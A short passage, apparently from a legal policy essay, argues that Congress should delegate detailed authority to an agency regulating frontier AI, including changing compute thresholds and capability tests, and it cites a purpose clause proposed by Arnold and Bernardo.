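These federal decisions give Congress a reason to delegate in detail rather than vaguely. Congress could say expressly that the agency may raise or lower the compute threshold, add or replace capability tests, and cover distilled models. Arnold and Bernardo would add a purpose clause to limit what the agency can change. In their example, updates could cover only models that are the most advanced so far in at least one domain, or that substantially increase the risk of a named harm. The second condition is essential, because a dangerous model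 that needs little compute may be a year behind the most advanced models by the time the agency finds it.
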